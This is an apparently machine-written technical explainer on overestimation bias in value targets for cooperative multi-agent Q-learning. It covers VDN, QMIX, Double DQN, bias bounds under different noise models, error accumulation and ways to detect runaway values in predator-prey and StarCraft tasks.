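# Unstable value targets from approximate maxima in cooperative multi-agent Q-learning

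## How agents learn together from bootstrapped value targets

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Researchers usually motivate it with robot swarms, sensor networks and autonomous cars, though most published experiments use video games and small simulated worlds. Many of its best-known methods descend from Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much future reward each action will bring and prefers the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning trains these estimates on targets that add the reward just received to the learner's own estimate of the most it can earn from then on. For a team, that second part is a maximum over every combination of the agents' actions, which a learner can seldom compute exactly. Errors in the maximum enter the targets, then the learned values, and then later targets.

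### The cooperative task

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it roughly as follows. At each time step the world is in some state s. Each of n agents receives an observation of its own, which may reveal little of s, and picks an action from its own list. The n choices together form the joint action u. The world then moves to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend on s and u, and the team receives a single number, the reward r. No agent has a private reward, so r alone does not tell an agent whether its own action helped. Because one observation can be nearly useless, each agent bases its choice on its history, the record of what it has observed and done so far. (Many papers write values as functions of s for short, although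 their networks take histories as input too.)

The team aims to maximize the expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over future rewards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. More importantly here, γ is also the fraction of any error in the next state's value that reaches the target, so at γ = 0.99 nearly all of the error is passed on.

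The joint value Q_tot(s, u) is the team's estimate of the return from taking joint action u in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Solving a Dec-POMDP exactly is infeasible for all but tiny problems (the finite-horizon case is NEXP-complete, which means roughly doubly exponential effort), so practical methods learn approximate values from experience. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the algorithm can use every agent's history and often the full state. Afterwards each agent must act on its own history alone. Researchers call this centralised training for decentralised execution.

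### Building the target

Suppose the team was in s, took u, received r and arrived in s′. The learner looks up its own values for the joint actions available in s′, takes the largest, multiplies it by γ and adds r:

y = r + γ max_u′ Q_tot(s′, u′)

A gradient step then moves Q_tot(s, u) towards y by reducing the squared difference between them. Only the first term of y, the reward r, comes from the environment. The second is the learner's own estimate, which is why researchers call y a bootstrapped target. When the episode ends at s′, there is no future to estimate, so the target is the reward alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements this by multiplying the second term by (1 − d), where d is 1 at the end of an episode and 0 otherwise.

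Team methods inherit two devices from the deep Q-network, or DQN, a single-agent algorithm of 2015 that represents the values with a neural network. One is the replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the learner draws random samples, so that it does not train only on whatever happened last. The other is the target network, a copy of the learned network whose parameters θ⁻ stay fixed between periodic updates. The learner computes the maximum with θ⁻ while it adjusts the current, or online, parameters θ:

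y = r + γ(1 − d) max_u′ Q_tot(s′, u′; θ⁻)

Without the copied target network, every gradient step would also change the target. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes StarCraft II experiments in which the buffer held the latest 5,000 episodes, each update used 32 of them, and the target network was at most 200 episodes old. The delay slows the feedback of errors but does not stop it. At the next copy, any error in θ is copied into θ⁻ and affects the targets for the next 200 episodes.

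The maximum in the formula does two jobs at once: it selects an action and it evaluates that action. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, traced a bias to this. If a value is too high by accident, the accident helps to get the action selected and then counts again in its evaluation. Their Double DQN rule gives the two jobs to different networks. The online network selects and the target network evaluates:

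u* = argmax_u′ Q_tot(s′, u′; θ)

y = r + γ(1 − d) Q_tot(s′, u*; θ⁻)

Double DQN is based on Double Q-learning, which trained two value functions on different experience. Double DQN instead reuses the target network as the second value function. This adds almost no computation, but the target network is an earlier copy of the online one and will tend to share its mistakes. Van Hasselt and colleagues acknowledged that the two are not fully decoupled, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) also describes the rule as only a partial remedy. Rashid and colleagues used Double DQN for every Q-learning method in their StarCraft II comparison. A baseline that follows their settings therefore already includes it, which is easy to forget when reading claims of improvement over that baseline.

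### Splitting the joint value among agents

With n agents and K actions each, the maximum runs over Kⁿ joint actions. In a StarCraft II battle between five learning marines and six enemies, each marine can move in four directions, stop, do nothing or attack one of the six enemies. That makes 12 actions per marine and 12⁵ = 248,832 joint actions. With 27 marines against 30 enemies, the count is about 10⁴². Not every action is available at every moment, but excluding the unavailable ones does not make the calculation feasible. The learner needs this maximum for every stored step in every batch.

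Value decomposition avoids the search by building Q_tot out of one utility per agent. A utility, Q_i, is agent i's learned score for each of its own actions, given its own history. What makes the construction work is a condition that Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named individual-global-max, or IGM:

argmax_u Q_tot(s, u) = (argmax Q_1, …, argmax Q_n)

If IGM holds, each agent can find its own best action among K entries, and the n actions together form the best joint action under Q_tot. For the five marines, this takes 60 look-ups and then one evaluation of Q_tot. IGM also lets the agents act independently after training, since their individual choices match what a central controller would pick. However, IGM only relates Q_tot to the agents' utilities and does not imply that Q_tot is correct.

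The simplest way to guarantee IGM is to sum the agents' utilities. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) did this with VDN in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, where Q_tot = Q_1 + … + Q_n. The sum is largest when each term is largest, so the maximum in the target becomes a sum of n maxima, each over one agent's actions. Sunehag and colleagues had found that a single learner over all joint actions could settle on one active agent and one "lazy" one, while agents who learned separately mistook the effects of their teammates' behaviour for effects of their own. VDN backpropagates the team's error through the sum into each agent's network. Because no Q_i is trained to predict a reward of its own, it is a utility rather than an estimate of return.

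*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) replaced the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network, and required that raising any agent's utility never lower Q_tot (∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every i). IGM follows from this restriction. If we start from any joint action and switch agent 1 to its highest-utility action, Q_tot cannot fall. The same holds as we switch each remaining agent in turn, so the joint action in which every agent takes its highest-utility action has a Q_tot at least as high as any other.

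QMIX enforces the restriction by keeping the weights of the mixing network non-negative. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, compute these weights from the state and take their absolute values. The mixing network's biases also come from the state but can have either sign. QMIX uses hypernetworks because, if the state entered the mixing network directly alongside the utilities, Q_tot would also have to be monotonic in the state, and there is no reason to require that.

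The mixing gradient is the derivative ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i. In VDN it is always 1, so an error of 0.1 in one utility adds an error of 0.1 to the joint value. In QMIX it depends on the state and the utilities, and training can increase it. Small errors in the utilities may then become several times larger in Q_tot and in the target.

### A target for two agents with two actions

Rashid and colleagues built a two-step game that is small enough to compute by hand. In State 1 only Agent 1's action matters, and it pays nothing at once. Action A leads to State 2A, where every joint action pays 7. Action B leads to State 2B, where the payoff depends on both agents. They set γ to 0.99 and had the agents act entirely at random during training, so that a lack of exploration could not explain the results. These are the payoffs in State 2B and the joint values that each method learned:

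| Joint action (Agent 1, Agent 2) | Payoff | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| A, B | 1 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| B, A | 1 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| B, B | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

When Agent 1 plays B in State 1, the reward r is 0 and the game continues, so d is 0. In State 2B, each agent compares its own two utilities, and under QMIX B has the higher utility for both. The mixing network gives (B, B) a value of 8.00, so the target is y = 0 + 0.99 × 8.00 = 7.92, which matches the value QMIX learned for B in State 1. The target for A is lower, at 0.99 × 7.00 = 6.93, so the team goes to State 2B and earns 8.

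VDN's largest value in State 2B is 6.51, so its target for B is about 6.44. Its target for A is 0.99 × 7.02, or about 6.95, so the VDN team chooses A and earns 7. VDN has the right joint action in State 2B, where both agents would play B, but the error in the size of the maximum causes the wrong choice one step earlier.

The Double DQN rule can change the target too. Suppose QMIX's target network holds the values in the table, but the online network has changed so that Agent 1's greedy action in State 2B is now A. The online network selects (A, B), the target network assigns it a value of 1.00, and y drops from 7.92 to 0.99. For a given target network, the rule can only lower the target or leave it unchanged.

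### How the maximum comes to be approximate

The maximum in a target can be wrong because the values are noisy, the function class is too narrow, or the search is incomplete. Distinguishing these causes is useful because they require different fixes.

Noise in value estimates biases their maximum upward. If two joint actions are both worth 5 and the learner estimates them at 4 and 6, the estimates are right on average, but their maximum is 6. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that estimation errors from any source can produce this bias, including randomness in the environment, imperfect function fitting and values that are still changing. They also pointed out that a uniform excess would be harmless because it preserves the ranking of actions. In practice the excess differs between states and actions, and bootstrapping spreads these false differences. The problem tends to worsen with team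 size because larger teams have more joint actions, and so more estimates that could be too high.

VDN fails in State 2B because its function class is too narrow. No sum of two utilities can equal 0, 1, 1 and 8. The best additive fit, with all four joint actions weighted equally, is −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5, which is close to what VDN learned, so more data would not help. This fit underestimates the maximum, and a remedy that lowers targets would make that error worse. QMIX has a wider function class, but it cannot exactly represent a task in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. *QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) went further. It splits each value into the value of the best action and a penalty for deviating from it, then weights the agents' penalties with positive numbers that may depend on the whole joint action. In theory it can represent every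 joint value that satisfies IGM, though Amato notes that implementations lose this generality under partial observation if they compute the weights from the state instead of the joint history.

The search for the maximum can be incomplete when Q_tot has a less restricted form, because the agents' utilities no longer guarantee finding it. QTRAN (Son et al.) trains an unrestricted joint network alongside a VDN-style sum of utilities, with penalties that push the two towards the same best joint action. Its target uses the unrestricted network's value for the joint action that the utilities select, which is not the maximum while the network and the sum disagree on the best action. Other methods improve one agent's action at a time, or pass messages along a graph of which agents affect each other. For any fixed set of estimates, an incomplete search can return a value below the maximum but not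 above it. It can therefore offset the upward bias caused by noise, so a learner whose values look about right on average may be making both errors.

### The test tasks

Most of the experimental evidence comes from two families of tasks. One is the multi-agent particle environments (MPE), simple worlds in which agents move about as particles. *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Pan, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) used an MPE predator-prey task in which three slow predators must surround a faster prey that has already learned to escape. QMIX's value estimates grew without bound on this task.

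The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, consists of small battles in StarCraft II in which each agent controls one unit with a limited field of view and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. Rashid and colleagues described 14 scenarios with between two and 27 learning agents, and scored methods by the share of test battles won. Difficulty varies widely. QMIX won 97% of battles in one scenario with eight units a side and 1% in another, where six units face 24. The win rate measures target quality only indirectly, because a team can play well with inaccurate values if they rank the actions correctly. SMACv2, a later revision, randomises unit types and starting positions, because on some of the original maps a policy could do well while making little use of its observations.

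## Estimating how much the maximum overstates value

Noise in the learner's estimates biases the maximum in a target upward, and under simple assumptions the size of this bias is easy to calculate. Several papers calculate it for teams, and their results seem to conflict. Depending on the paper, the bias barely grows with team size, grows with its square root, or grows in proportion to it. The results differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about the noise.

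### Why the maximum of unbiased estimates is too high

Let X_u be the learner's estimate for joint action u in the next state, and suppose that every estimate is right on average. The largest estimate is never smaller than X_u, whichever u we pick, so its expectation is never smaller than E[X_u]. That holds for the best joint action too, which gives

E[max_u X_u] ≥ max_u E[X_u]

The right-hand side is the value that belongs in the target, and the left-hand side is what the target contains on average over the errors that training might have produced. Any one network has a single set of errors, so its maximum can still be too low. The difference between the two sides is the overestimation bias of the maximum, and γ times this bias enters the target. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt traced Q-learning's overestimation to using the maximum estimated value in place of the maximum expected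 value.

The two sides are equal only if the same action always has the highest estimate, so the bias depends on how large the noise is relative to the gaps between true values. Suppose two actions have estimates with independent errors, uniform between −b and b. If their true values differ by g, with g at most 2b, the bias is (2b − g)³/(24b²). This is b/3 when the true values are equal and b/24 when they differ by b. At gaps of 2b or more, the errors cannot change the order of the actions, so there is no bias. In State 2B of the two-step game, VDN's best additive fit separates each agent's two actions by 4, so uniform noise of up to ±2 on the utilities adds no upward bias, and the expected maximum stays 1.5 too low.

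### Uniform noise on every action

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the case of m actions with equal true values and independent errors uniform on (−b, b). A picture gives their result without the integral. Drop m points at random on an interval of length 2b. They cut it into m + 1 pieces, each with an average length of 2b/(m + 1). The highest point lies one piece below the top, so its average position is

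b − 2b/(m + 1) = b(m − 1)/(m + 1)

This is 0.33b for two actions, 0.82b for ten and 0.98b for a hundred. It never exceeds b, because no single error does.

The bias is largest when the true values are equal, and otherwise lies between zero and this figure. Thrun and Schwartz expected it to be close to the upper limit in navigation tasks, where many moves lead to about equally good places, and near zero in games, where few moves are good. Team tasks probably contain many near-ties, because one agent's choice often makes little difference while its teammates do the work.

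Pan and colleagues used the same kind of noise to argue that overestimation is worse for teams. With n agents and K actions each, they drew the estimate for every joint action independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The true maximum is then 1/2 and the expected largest estimate is Kⁿ/(Kⁿ + 1), which is the formula above with b = 1/2 and m = Kⁿ, shifted up by 1/2. The expected maximum approaches 1 quickly, but most of the rise is already present with one agent. With K = 10, it is 0.909 for one agent and 0.99999 for five, so the bias grows from 0.41 to 0.50, or by 22%. Under bounded noise, a larger joint action space cannot by itself make overestimation much worse for a team than for one agent with ten actions.

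### Gaussian noise on every joint action

Gaussian errors have no upper limit, so each extra joint action keeps raising the expected largest one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, a method that averages targets over similar joint actions, gave an upper bound for this case. If the error on every joint action is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the bias is at most

σ√(2n ln K)

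To derive it, let M = Kⁿ be the number of joint actions and let Z_u be the error on u divided by σ. For any t > 0, Jensen's inequality gives exp(t·E[max Z]) ≤ E[exp(t·max Z)]. The largest of M positive numbers cannot exceed their sum, so the right-hand side is at most M·E[exp(tZ)], which for a standard normal variable equals M·exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[max Z] ≤ (ln M)/t + t/2

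The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln M), where it equals √(2 ln M). Multiplying by σ and writing ln M as n ln K completes the proof.

For five agents with ten actions each, the bound is 4.80σ. This is fairly tight, since the expected maximum of 100,000 independent normal errors is about 4.38σ. For a single agent with ten actions, the expected maximum is 1.54σ. Going from one agent to five therefore nearly triples the bias, whereas with uniform noise the same change raised it by a fifth.

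Li and colleagues state their theorem for independent errors, but the proof does not need independence, because replacing the maximum by the sum works however correlated the errors are. The bound therefore also applies to VDN and QMIX, provided that σ describes the error in Q_tot. However, correlation can make the bound less informative. If all 100,000 joint actions shared one error, the maximum would have no bias, but the bound would still be 4.80σ. A bound that rises with team size is thus weak evidence that the bias also rises.

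### Noise on the utilities

With five agents and ten actions each, a learner that decomposes the joint value computes all 100,000 joint values from 50 utilities, using five for each, so their errors are not independent. Two joint actions that differ in one agent's choice share the other four utilities, so their errors have a correlation of 0.8 if the joint value is a plain sum and the utilities have equal, independent noise. Thrun and Schwartz warned in a footnote that approximation errors are generally dependent and that the effect is hard to quantify. Decomposition makes this particular dependence easy to handle, because IGM splits the joint maximum into n separate maxima, each over K utilities.

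Gan, Zhang and Tan (2020), in *Stabilizing Q Learning Via Soft Mellowmax Operator*, derived the bias on this basis. They assumed that each agent's actions have equal true utilities, that the errors are independent and uniform on (−b, b), and that every mixing gradient lies between two constants, l ≥ 0 and L. Let Z_i be the largest of agent i's K errors. Maximizing over noisy utilities raises the mixing network's i-th input by Z_i, and each unit of that rise adds between l and L to Q_tot. Adding up over the agents gives

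n·l·E[Z_i] ≤ bias of max Q_tot ≤ n·L·E[Z_i], where E[Z_i] = b(K − 1)/(K + 1)

The number of joint actions, Kⁿ, no longer appears. For VDN both constants are 1, so the result is exact: five agents with ten actions overstate the maximum by 5 × 0.82b = 4.09b. (The bias in the target is γ times this. A restatement by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer*, leaves γ out of the two outer terms.)

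Gan and colleagues concluded that overestimation is proportional to the number of agents. For VDN, this follows if the noise on each utility stays the same as the team grows. For QMIX, l and L would also have to stay the same, and the architecture does not fix them. The mixing weights have no upper limit, and l can be zero, which makes the lower bound zero. The StarCraft experiments in the same paper do not test the proportionality, because the six maps differ in many ways besides team size.

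The bounds can also be very wide. If the five mixing gradients in a state are 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, the bias lies between 2.0b and 12.3b by the lemma. If the gradients stay roughly constant over the range of the noise, a better estimate is their sum times E[Z_i], here 7 × 0.82b = 5.7b. Anyone training QMIX can compute that sum for a batch of states and track whether it grows.

The proof has a small gap because it multiplies Z_i by L to get an upper bound, which is valid only when Z_i is positive. With ten actions, an agent's errors are all negative in only 1 of 1,024 draws on average, so the gap hardly matters. But with two actions, they are all negative a quarter of the time. If the mixing gradient were L for positive errors and near zero for negative ones, the bias would be 0.42Lb per agent, which exceeds the lemma's bound of 0.33Lb.

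The lemma also assumes that true utilities exist, meaning utilities from which the mixing network would produce the correct joint values. No such utilities exist when the function class is too narrow, as with VDN in State 2B. The lemma then describes the noise around the best available fit, and the projection error is an additional error that can be positive or negative.

### Summing against averaging

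*REValueD* (Ireland and Montana, 2024) compared the overestimation bias of decomposed values with that of learning each joint value separately. It studied single controllers with many action dimensions, such as a simulated humanoid with 21, where each dimension has its own utility, much as an agent does. It built on DecQN, which defines the joint value as the mean of the utilities. Assuming errors uniform on (−b, b) in the utilities with decomposition and in the joint values without it, the paper proved that the mean has at most as much bias as the undecomposed learner and the sum has at least as much. For five agents with ten actions each, the bias is 0.82b for the mean, 1.00b without decomposition and 4.09b for the sum.

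Both forms of decomposition raise the variance of the target. In the same example, the standard deviation of the maximum is about 0.00002b without decomposition, 0.07b for the mean and 0.37b for the sum. The undecomposed learner overstates tied joint actions by almost exactly b every time, because among 100,000 errors one is nearly always close to the limit. Such a nearly uniform excess does less harm than its size suggests. (Ireland and Montana use an ensemble to bring the variance down.)

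They also ran DecQN with a sum in place of the mean on simulated control tasks, with ten runs per task. The sum generally performed worse, and they thought its higher bias was the likely reason. Switching to a sum also changes the step size, so the experiment cannot establish that bias was the cause. In plain gradient descent, one step with the same learning rate moves a sum of five utilities 25 times as far as it moves their mean. They used the Adam optimiser, which reduces this difference but does not remove it.

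The assumption of equal noise deserves more scrutiny than the theorems. A sum and a mean can represent the same joint values, but the mean needs utilities n times as large. If errors scale with the size of the numbers a network has to learn, those utilities will have n times the noise, and the mean loses all of its advantage. The two structures can also be compared with the error variance of Q_tot held fixed. Suppose Q_tot has a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, and is built from five utilities with independent errors. Under a sum, each utility has a standard deviation of σ/√5, or 0.447σ. The expected largest of ten standard normal errors is 1.54, so the bias is 5 × 1.54 × 0.447σ, or about 3.44σ. Under a mean, each utility has a standard deviation of √5σ, and the bias is again 3.44σ.

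The table gives the bias of the maximum for five agents with ten actions under both assumptions and both shapes of noise:

| Noise | Undecomposed | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on (−b, b) for every learned number | 1.00b | 4.09b | 0.82b |
| Gaussian, standard deviation s for every learned number | 4.38s | 7.69s | 1.54s |
| Uniform, error variance of Q_tot fixed at b²/3 | 1.00b | 1.83b | 1.83b |
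| Gaussian, error variance of Q_tot fixed at σ² | 4.38σ | 3.44σ | 3.44σ |

Summing utilities quadruples the bias in the top row and lowers it by a fifth in the bottom row. It still increases the bias in the third row, because a single uniform error cannot exceed b but a sum of five can reach well beyond it. Summing also changes how the bias grows with team size. The bias rises in proportion to n if each utility keeps the same noise, and in proportion to √n if Q_tot does. How much overestimation worsens with more agents therefore depends on how the noise scales.

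A builder can measure how much estimates of Q_tot vary by training several copies of the learner from different random seeds and comparing their values for the same histories and joint actions. Repeating this with a larger team shows how the variation changes with team size. Comparing the agents' utilities directly is less reliable, because one agent's utilities can all shift up and another's down without changing Q_tot. Subtracting each agent's average utility first removes these shifts.

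The table also assumes that the ten errors within one agent are independent, but all ten come from one network and will have a component in common. This shared component raises or lowers every utility together, so it does not affect which one is largest. If the errors are Gaussian and every pair has correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which halves it at ρ = 0.75. The entries for the sum and the mean are therefore better read as upper estimates.

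### How the error accumulates over time

All of these figures describe a single backup, the step in which the learner computes a target from the next state's values and fits it. Suppose that at every backup and in every state the maximum overstates the learner's own values by a constant c, and that the learner fits each target exactly. If the values are too high by e_k after k rounds, then after the next round they are too high by

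e_(k+1) = γ(e_k + c)

Starting from no error, this gives γc, then γc + γ²c, and so on. The series approaches

γc/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 the limit is 99c. With c = 4.09b, as for VDN in the example above, the values would end up about 405b too high, so even slight noise in the utilities can produce a large error. The error is smaller in short episodes, because the target at the end of an episode contains no maximum. With ten further backups before the end, the error is at most 9.5c, and with a hundred it is at most 63c.

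This error stays finite but can still ruin the policy. Thrun and Schwartz considered a task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 before then. The last action before the goal is worth 1, and the action before that should be worth γ, but the overstatement raises the learner's estimate of it to γ(1 + c). If this exceeds 1, being farther from the goal looks better than reaching it, so they expected Q-learning to fail whenever γ > 1/(1 + c). At γ = 0.99, this condition is met once c exceeds about 0.01, or 1% of the reward.

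Their experiments fit this account. They trained a simulated robot with five possible moves to reach a goal, using several kinds of function approximator and values of γ from 0.1 to 0.98. Even the most successful approximator failed completely at 0.98. With one of the weaker approximators, learned values often exceeded the correct ones by 10 or more, although no return could be higher than 1. At γ = 0.98, a constant c of about 0.2 accumulates to an excess of 10, so errors of that size can occur even if the values do not grow without bound.

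Real learners take small gradient steps towards a target instead of fitting it exactly. Yang and colleagues calculated the effect of one step when the target is too high by Δy and the learner's values are otherwise correct. With learning rate α, and treating the utilities as free parameters, the step raises each Q_i by 2αΔy times its mixing gradient. Q_tot then rises by about 2αΔy times the sum of the squared mixing gradients. They took this as a reason to restrain the gradients during training as well as lower the targets. For a fixed target and small steps, however, the squared gradients only determine how fast Q_tot approaches the target. Repeated steps still leave it too high by Δy. The gradients can keep Q_tot from settling at the target once α times the sum of their squares exceeds 1, because each step then overshoots by more than the error it was correcting.

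The accumulated error has a limit because discounting shrinks the existing error each round. If two sets of values differ by at most e, their maxima also differ by at most e, and the target multiplies that difference by γ. Each round therefore keeps at most a fraction γ of the existing error and adds γc. The loss and the addition balance when the error reaches γc/(1 − γ). Gan and colleagues used the same argument to bound the error from replacing the maximum with a softer operator.

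The argument needs c to stay constant. Suppose instead that the overstatement has a part proportional to the error already present, so that it equals c + κe_k. The recursion becomes

e_(k+1) = γ(c + (1 + κ)e_k)

and the error grows without limit once γ(1 + κ) reaches 1. At γ = 0.99, a κ of about 0.0101 is enough. QMIX could supply such a term if its mixing gradients rise along with the values. The unbounded growth that Pan and colleagues saw in predator-prey requires either feedback of this sort or a fitting step that magnifies errors, since a constant bias from the maximum would have levelled off.

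## Detecting runaway values and tracing their cause

The error caused by a constant bias in the maximum eventually levels off, whereas feedback can push values up without limit. The two look much the same early in training, and values also rise in a healthy run as the team improves. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the values with actual returns and finding which part of the learner is raising the values.

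### What to log during training

A useful log contains Q_tot for the stored joint actions, the greedy Q_tot that enters the targets, and each agent's utilities and mixing gradient. These are best computed on a fixed set of stored histories, because fresh samples would mix changes in the network with changes in the data. On a logarithmic axis, values that grow by a constant factor form a straight line, while values that approach a limit flatten out.

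The size of the rewards gives a test for runaway values that needs no extra simulation. If no reward exceeds R in size, no return can exceed R/(1 − γ). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) applied this limit to single-agent learners on 57 Atari games. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in size, and they called estimates beyond that soft divergence. It occurred in 61% of the runs that used plain Q-learning without a target network. Estimates often passed a million and then fell back below 100, and no run overflowed. An estimate beyond the limit is therefore certainly wrong, but it may not keep growing.

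A rising mixing gradient is a warning only if the utilities do not shrink to match, because the two can change in opposite directions without affecting Q_tot. For example, if all the utilities halve and the first-layer weights of QMIX's mixing network double, every mixing gradient doubles but Q_tot stays the same for every joint action.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, proposed the spike ratio, which is the largest absolute weight in a layer divided by the 99th percentile of that layer's absolute weights. The ratio rose more when the learner reused its experience more often. They treat this rise as a sign that the network is losing its ability to adapt, which can happen without the values diverging.

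### Comparing estimates with returns

The most direct check is to let the current team play and compare its returns with its estimates. Pan and colleagues drew 100 states from the replay buffer at each measurement and averaged their estimated values. They then ran the current greedy policy from those states and averaged the discounted returns. To compare methods that earn different amounts, they normalised the difference:

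normalised bias = 100 × (estimated value − true value) / |true value|

An estimate of 12 against a return of 10 gives a normalised bias of 20%. If the policy then deteriorates until it earns 1 while the estimate stays at 12, the bias rises to 1,100%. A plot of the normalised bias should therefore come with the estimate and the return.

Starting from a stored state requires a simulator that can be reset to it, and agents with recurrent networks also need their earlier observations. In *QVMix and QVMix-Max*, Leroy, Ernst and colleagues (2020) avoided this by running ordinary test episodes and comparing the mixing network's estimate at every visited state with the discounted rewards from that point on. Adding up the rewards that followed a state in the replay buffer takes even less computation. However, those rewards came from older policies that were still exploring, so they usually understate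 the current policy's return and make the bias look larger.

Time limits can also distort the result. Suppose a team earns the same reward at every step, the simulator stops after 25 more steps, and the learner bootstraps past this cut-off as if play continued. At γ = 0.99, the correct value is then 4.5 times the return the test measures, so even exact values would appear 350% too high. The test and the targets therefore have to treat the end of an episode the same way.

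### What the comparison misses

The "true value" in this check is the value of the current greedy policy, which may be far from the best one. If V^π is the current policy's value and V* the optimal value, the measured difference splits into two parts:

estimate − V^π = (estimate − V*) + (V* − V^π)

The second part is never negative, so a positive reading may reflect a poor policy as well as inflated estimates. Values can also be well below the optimum even when the reading is zero.

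Bias measured on test episodes can miss errors in states the team never enters, as happens with VDN in the two-step game. VDN's target for the greedy action in State 1 is about 6.95 and the team collects a discounted 6.93, so the measured bias is 0.3%, although the best policy would collect 7.92. The team never enters State 2B, where VDN's estimate is 6.51 against a return of 8, a bias of −19%. States drawn from the replay buffer would include State 2B, so sampling from the buffer is better where the simulator allows it.

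Either version tests only the value of the greedy joint action in each state, not the values of the other joint actions, which determine whether the ranking is right.

### Runaway values in predator-prey

Pan and colleagues' main evidence comes from the predator-prey task. Each of the three predators has five actions, so there are only 125 joint actions. The prey had trained for 10,000 episodes beforehand and no longer changed. Pan and colleagues trained QMIX with γ = 0.99, the Double DQN rule and five random seeds. They updated the target network every 800 episodes instead of every 200 because QMIX did not learn with the usual StarCraft II settings.

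QMIX's estimates grew without bound and its returns collapsed. The utilities rose, and the mixing gradients and the mixing network's weights increased rapidly throughout training, so each error in a utility had a growing effect on Q_tot. The task has few joint actions, so the size of the joint action space is unlikely to explain this growth.

The first attempted fix was to clip the utilities. The target used the smaller of the online and target networks' utilities for each agent's greedy action in the next state. The utilities then rose more slowly, but the mixing gradients kept growing, Q_tot still exploded and the returns still fell. Clipping Q_tot in the same way produced even larger estimates.

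They then left the utilities alone and added a penalty on the squared mixing gradients, λ(∂Q_tot/∂Q_i)², to the loss. With a tuned λ, the penalty kept the gradients small early in training, but the utilities grew and Q_tot again became very large. Combining the clipping with the penalty also failed, as did an ordinary penalty on the size of all the network's parameters.

The form of the loss suggests why values can run away. The squared error falls as Q_tot approaches the target, whatever combination of utilities and mixing weights produces Q_tot. As long as the target rises, gradient descent will raise whichever of them is free to move. Clipping does little to hold back the target because one network is an older copy of the other, so when both rise, their minimum also rises after a delay. The gradient penalty has a fixed coefficient, while the squared error grows with the values. Errors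 ten times as large add a hundred times as much to the loss, so a penalty that works early in training can become negligible.

The combination still allows overestimation to build up in a third way, through the mixing network's biases, which can raise Q_tot in a state without changing any utility or mixing gradient. Yang and colleagues pointed out this problem and penalised the biases along with the weights. It is uncertain whether this is why Pan and colleagues' combined repair failed, since they left the theory of the explosion to later work. Their own remedy acts on Q_tot directly, by tying it to observed returns.

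Yang and colleagues reproduced the explosion in three MPE tasks. It was most severe in the task with only two learning agents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that overestimation mainly affects large teams. They also produced it on four SMAC maps by adding random noise of at most 0.02 to every input feature. In one MPE task and one of these maps, QMIX's mixing gradients were orders of magnitude larger than those of DEMAR, their more stable method. When they trained a transformer-based learner on a map with ten agents, Q_tot in one run became too large for the computer to represent, which had not happened in any of the Atari runs.

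Unlike Pan and colleagues, they found that taking the smaller of two joint values controlled the estimates in predator-prey, though not in the two-agent task. Their use of two separate mixing networks, rather than an old and a new copy of one, may account for the difference.

### Measured bias in other methods

Pan and colleagues applied the same bias measurement to other methods in predator-prey. QMIX and Weighted QMIX, a variant that gives better joint actions more weight in the loss, had a large and rapidly increasing bias. VDN's estimates rose more slowly towards the end of training but were still far too high. QTRAN, QPLEX and MADDPG also overestimated substantially. MADDPG is an actor-critic method whose value network takes the whole joint action as input and does not decompose it.

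Overestimation is therefore not specific to QMIX's mixing network, but it grew fastest in the two methods that use a monotonic mixing network. VDN cannot amplify errors through its mixing gradients, which are always 1. Its target network was also copied every 200 episodes rather than every 800, which should have sped up any feedback, so this difference does not explain VDN's slower growth. However, the evidence comes from one task with five seeds, and QPLEX did not show the same explosion even though it also learns positive weights for combining its agents' values.

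Leroy and colleagues measured bias on two SMAC maps. Besides QMIX they tested MAVEN, a version of QMIX with better exploration, and two methods of their own. QVMix trains a separate network V for the value of each state and uses r + γV(s′) as the target for Q_tot, so no maximum enters its targets. QVMix-Max uses the same target for Q_tot but trains V on targets that do contain the maximum. The table sets their bias findings beside the average win rates at the end of training, over ten runs per map:

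| Method | Values above returns | Win rate, 2m_vs_1z | Win rate, 3s5z |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | Yes | 100% | 40% |
| MAVEN | Yes | 100% | 40.8% |
| QVMix | No | 100% | 86.6% |
| QVMix-Max | No | 96.6% | 43.3% |

Leroy and colleagues attributed the better policies of their two methods to more accurate values, but the win rates support this only weakly. QMIX overestimated on the easy map and still won every battle. On the harder map, QVMix-Max did not overestimate but won barely more often than QMIX. QVMix's V also learns from data that older policies collected, which alone would tend to keep its estimates low. The measurements do confirm that QMIX overestimates on standard SMAC maps, as Li and colleagues also found, but a moderate bias there does not necessarily ruin a policy.

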